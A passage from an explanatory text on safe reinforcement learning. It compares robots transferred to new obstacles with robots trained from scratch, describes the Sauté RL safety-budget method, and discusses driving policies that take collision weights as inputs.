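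The robots trained among walls whose positions changed in every episode. Knight and Achiam then replaced the walls with poles, or with simulated people who moved as real people had in recordings. Point is a simple robot that controls its speed and heading directly, and Doggo has four legs and must learn to walk. The table compares the copied robots, before any further training, with robots trained from scratch among the new obstacles.

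| Robot and obstacles | Cost, trained from scratch | Cost, copied | Return, trained from scratch | Return, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 0.4 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 756 |
| Point, people | 16 | 5.5 | 1,040 | 935 |
| Doggo, poles | 1.8 | 3.1 | 800 | 877 |
| Doggo, people | 2.2 | 3.9 | 965 | 946 |

Three of the four copied robots stayed well within the limit. The program counted 1,000 collisions for the fourth, a hundred times the limit and as many as it would count for a robot that touched an obstacle at every step of a full episode. Knight and Achiam warn that a robot that has never seen round objects can get stuck between poles. The fourth robot did well among people, but collisions were counted more leniently there. Because people could fall on the robot, the program counted only the first contact with each person, so a robot pressed against someone for 500 steps would have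 had one collision counted.

The researchers then let the Doggo robots continue training among the new obstacles. These robots collided far less there than the ones that started from scratch, because most of their collisions had already happened among the walls. For a company, that reduction may matter more than the result before retraining. Knight and Achiam attribute the success mostly to the similarity of the environments.

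Giving the robot its latest reward and cost as inputs also helped, because it learned to step back after a contact. Without that information, small errors in its predictions could leave it leaning against a wall and incurring repeated costs.

### A budget for every episode

If a hospital wants every shift to stay within the limit and not just the average shift, the robot has to know how much of its allowance it has used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining safety budget z to the state. It starts at d, and each step's cost l reduces it:

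z ← (z − l)/γ_l

γ_l is a discount factor for costs. The researchers set it to 1 in their experiments, so z is what remains of the budget. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty n at every step instead. In theory n is infinite, so any policy with a finite score stays within the budget in every episode with probability one.

With a budget of one collision per shift, the robot in environment A could take the shortcut until its first collision, then the detour for the rest of the shift. In environment D, where every trip carries a 10% risk, it could make ten trips on average before a collision forced it to park. A budget of zero would keep it parked from the start. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that such a criterion can be too restrictive for some applications.

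In a task where an agent balances a double pendulum, methods that limited the average learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average was acceptable, but individual episodes went far over the limit. A delivery robot could similarly meet an average collision limit by driving recklessly from one dock and carefully from the rest. The PID update made training somewhat steadier but led to similar final behaviour, because it also targets the average.

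On a simpler pendulum, Sootla and colleagues added the budget to three standard algorithms, and every test episode stayed within it. In a Safety Gym task with a much larger state, a few episodes exceeded the budget, while the methods that limited the average exceeded it regularly. When the researchers hid z from the double-pendulum agent but kept the penalty, the agent became overcautious and left much of its budget unused.

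The penalty n must still be set by hand, but its exact value matters less because it only has to be large. For the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced violations. At 10,000 and above, a few more episodes went wrong, which the researchers attributed to numerical problems. The method does nothing to prevent violations during training, and each additional limit enlarges the state.

Because the budget is an input, the company can change it without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and these stayed within budget when tested at 40 and 80. Policies trained only at 60 performed about as well as ones trained for 40 or 80, except that they went over the limit in a few episodes.

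### One policy for many weights

The collision weight can also be an input to the policy. The best-known example is Gigaflow, a driving simulator in which copies of one policy control all the cars. According to *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the policy learned to drive from 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human examples. Sisask built a similar system, which randomly draws each car's weights for collisions, for leaving the road and for other faults, and gives them to the policy as inputs. One network therefore learns to drive recklessly when the collision weight is low and cautiously when it is high.

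With such a policy, a company would not have to choose a weight before training. It could run the robot in a simulation of the new building at several weights, count the collisions and keep a weight that meets its limit. Each trial would take some test driving instead of a training run. This would work only if the policy had trained in similar buildings and over a range of weights that included a suitable one.

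In Sisask's measurements, where collision weights ranged from 0 to 1, pairs in which both cars had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, although random draws would put such a car in only 19% of pairs. When one car had a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference. The collision rate at a given weight therefore depends on the other cars on the road, and a cautious weight chosen in one kind of traffic may not be enough in another.

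Cars with a very low weight for leaving the road did so more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 changed nothing. Sisask suggests that cars gain little from hitting the edge of the road, so even a small penalty removes the incentive. With a policy like this, the designer can see such a plateau by adjusting the weight, whereas an ordinary sweep would need a new training run for every value.

Even if the company chooses the weight afterwards, there are still collision rates that no single weight reliably produces. In environment A, no dial setting reliably gives one collision per 100 trips, so the company would have to keep changing the setting during operation, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do with their weights.

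Learning many driving styles at once may also make each of them worse. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) compares several ways of training varied drivers and scores them by how often a car reaches its goal without a collision. A policy that took three Gigaflow-style reward weights as inputs, for goals, collisions and leaving the road, scored 94.7%. Three other methods that produce varied drivers without such inputs scored between 98.3% and 99.3%, so the policy with reward weights failed at least three times as often.
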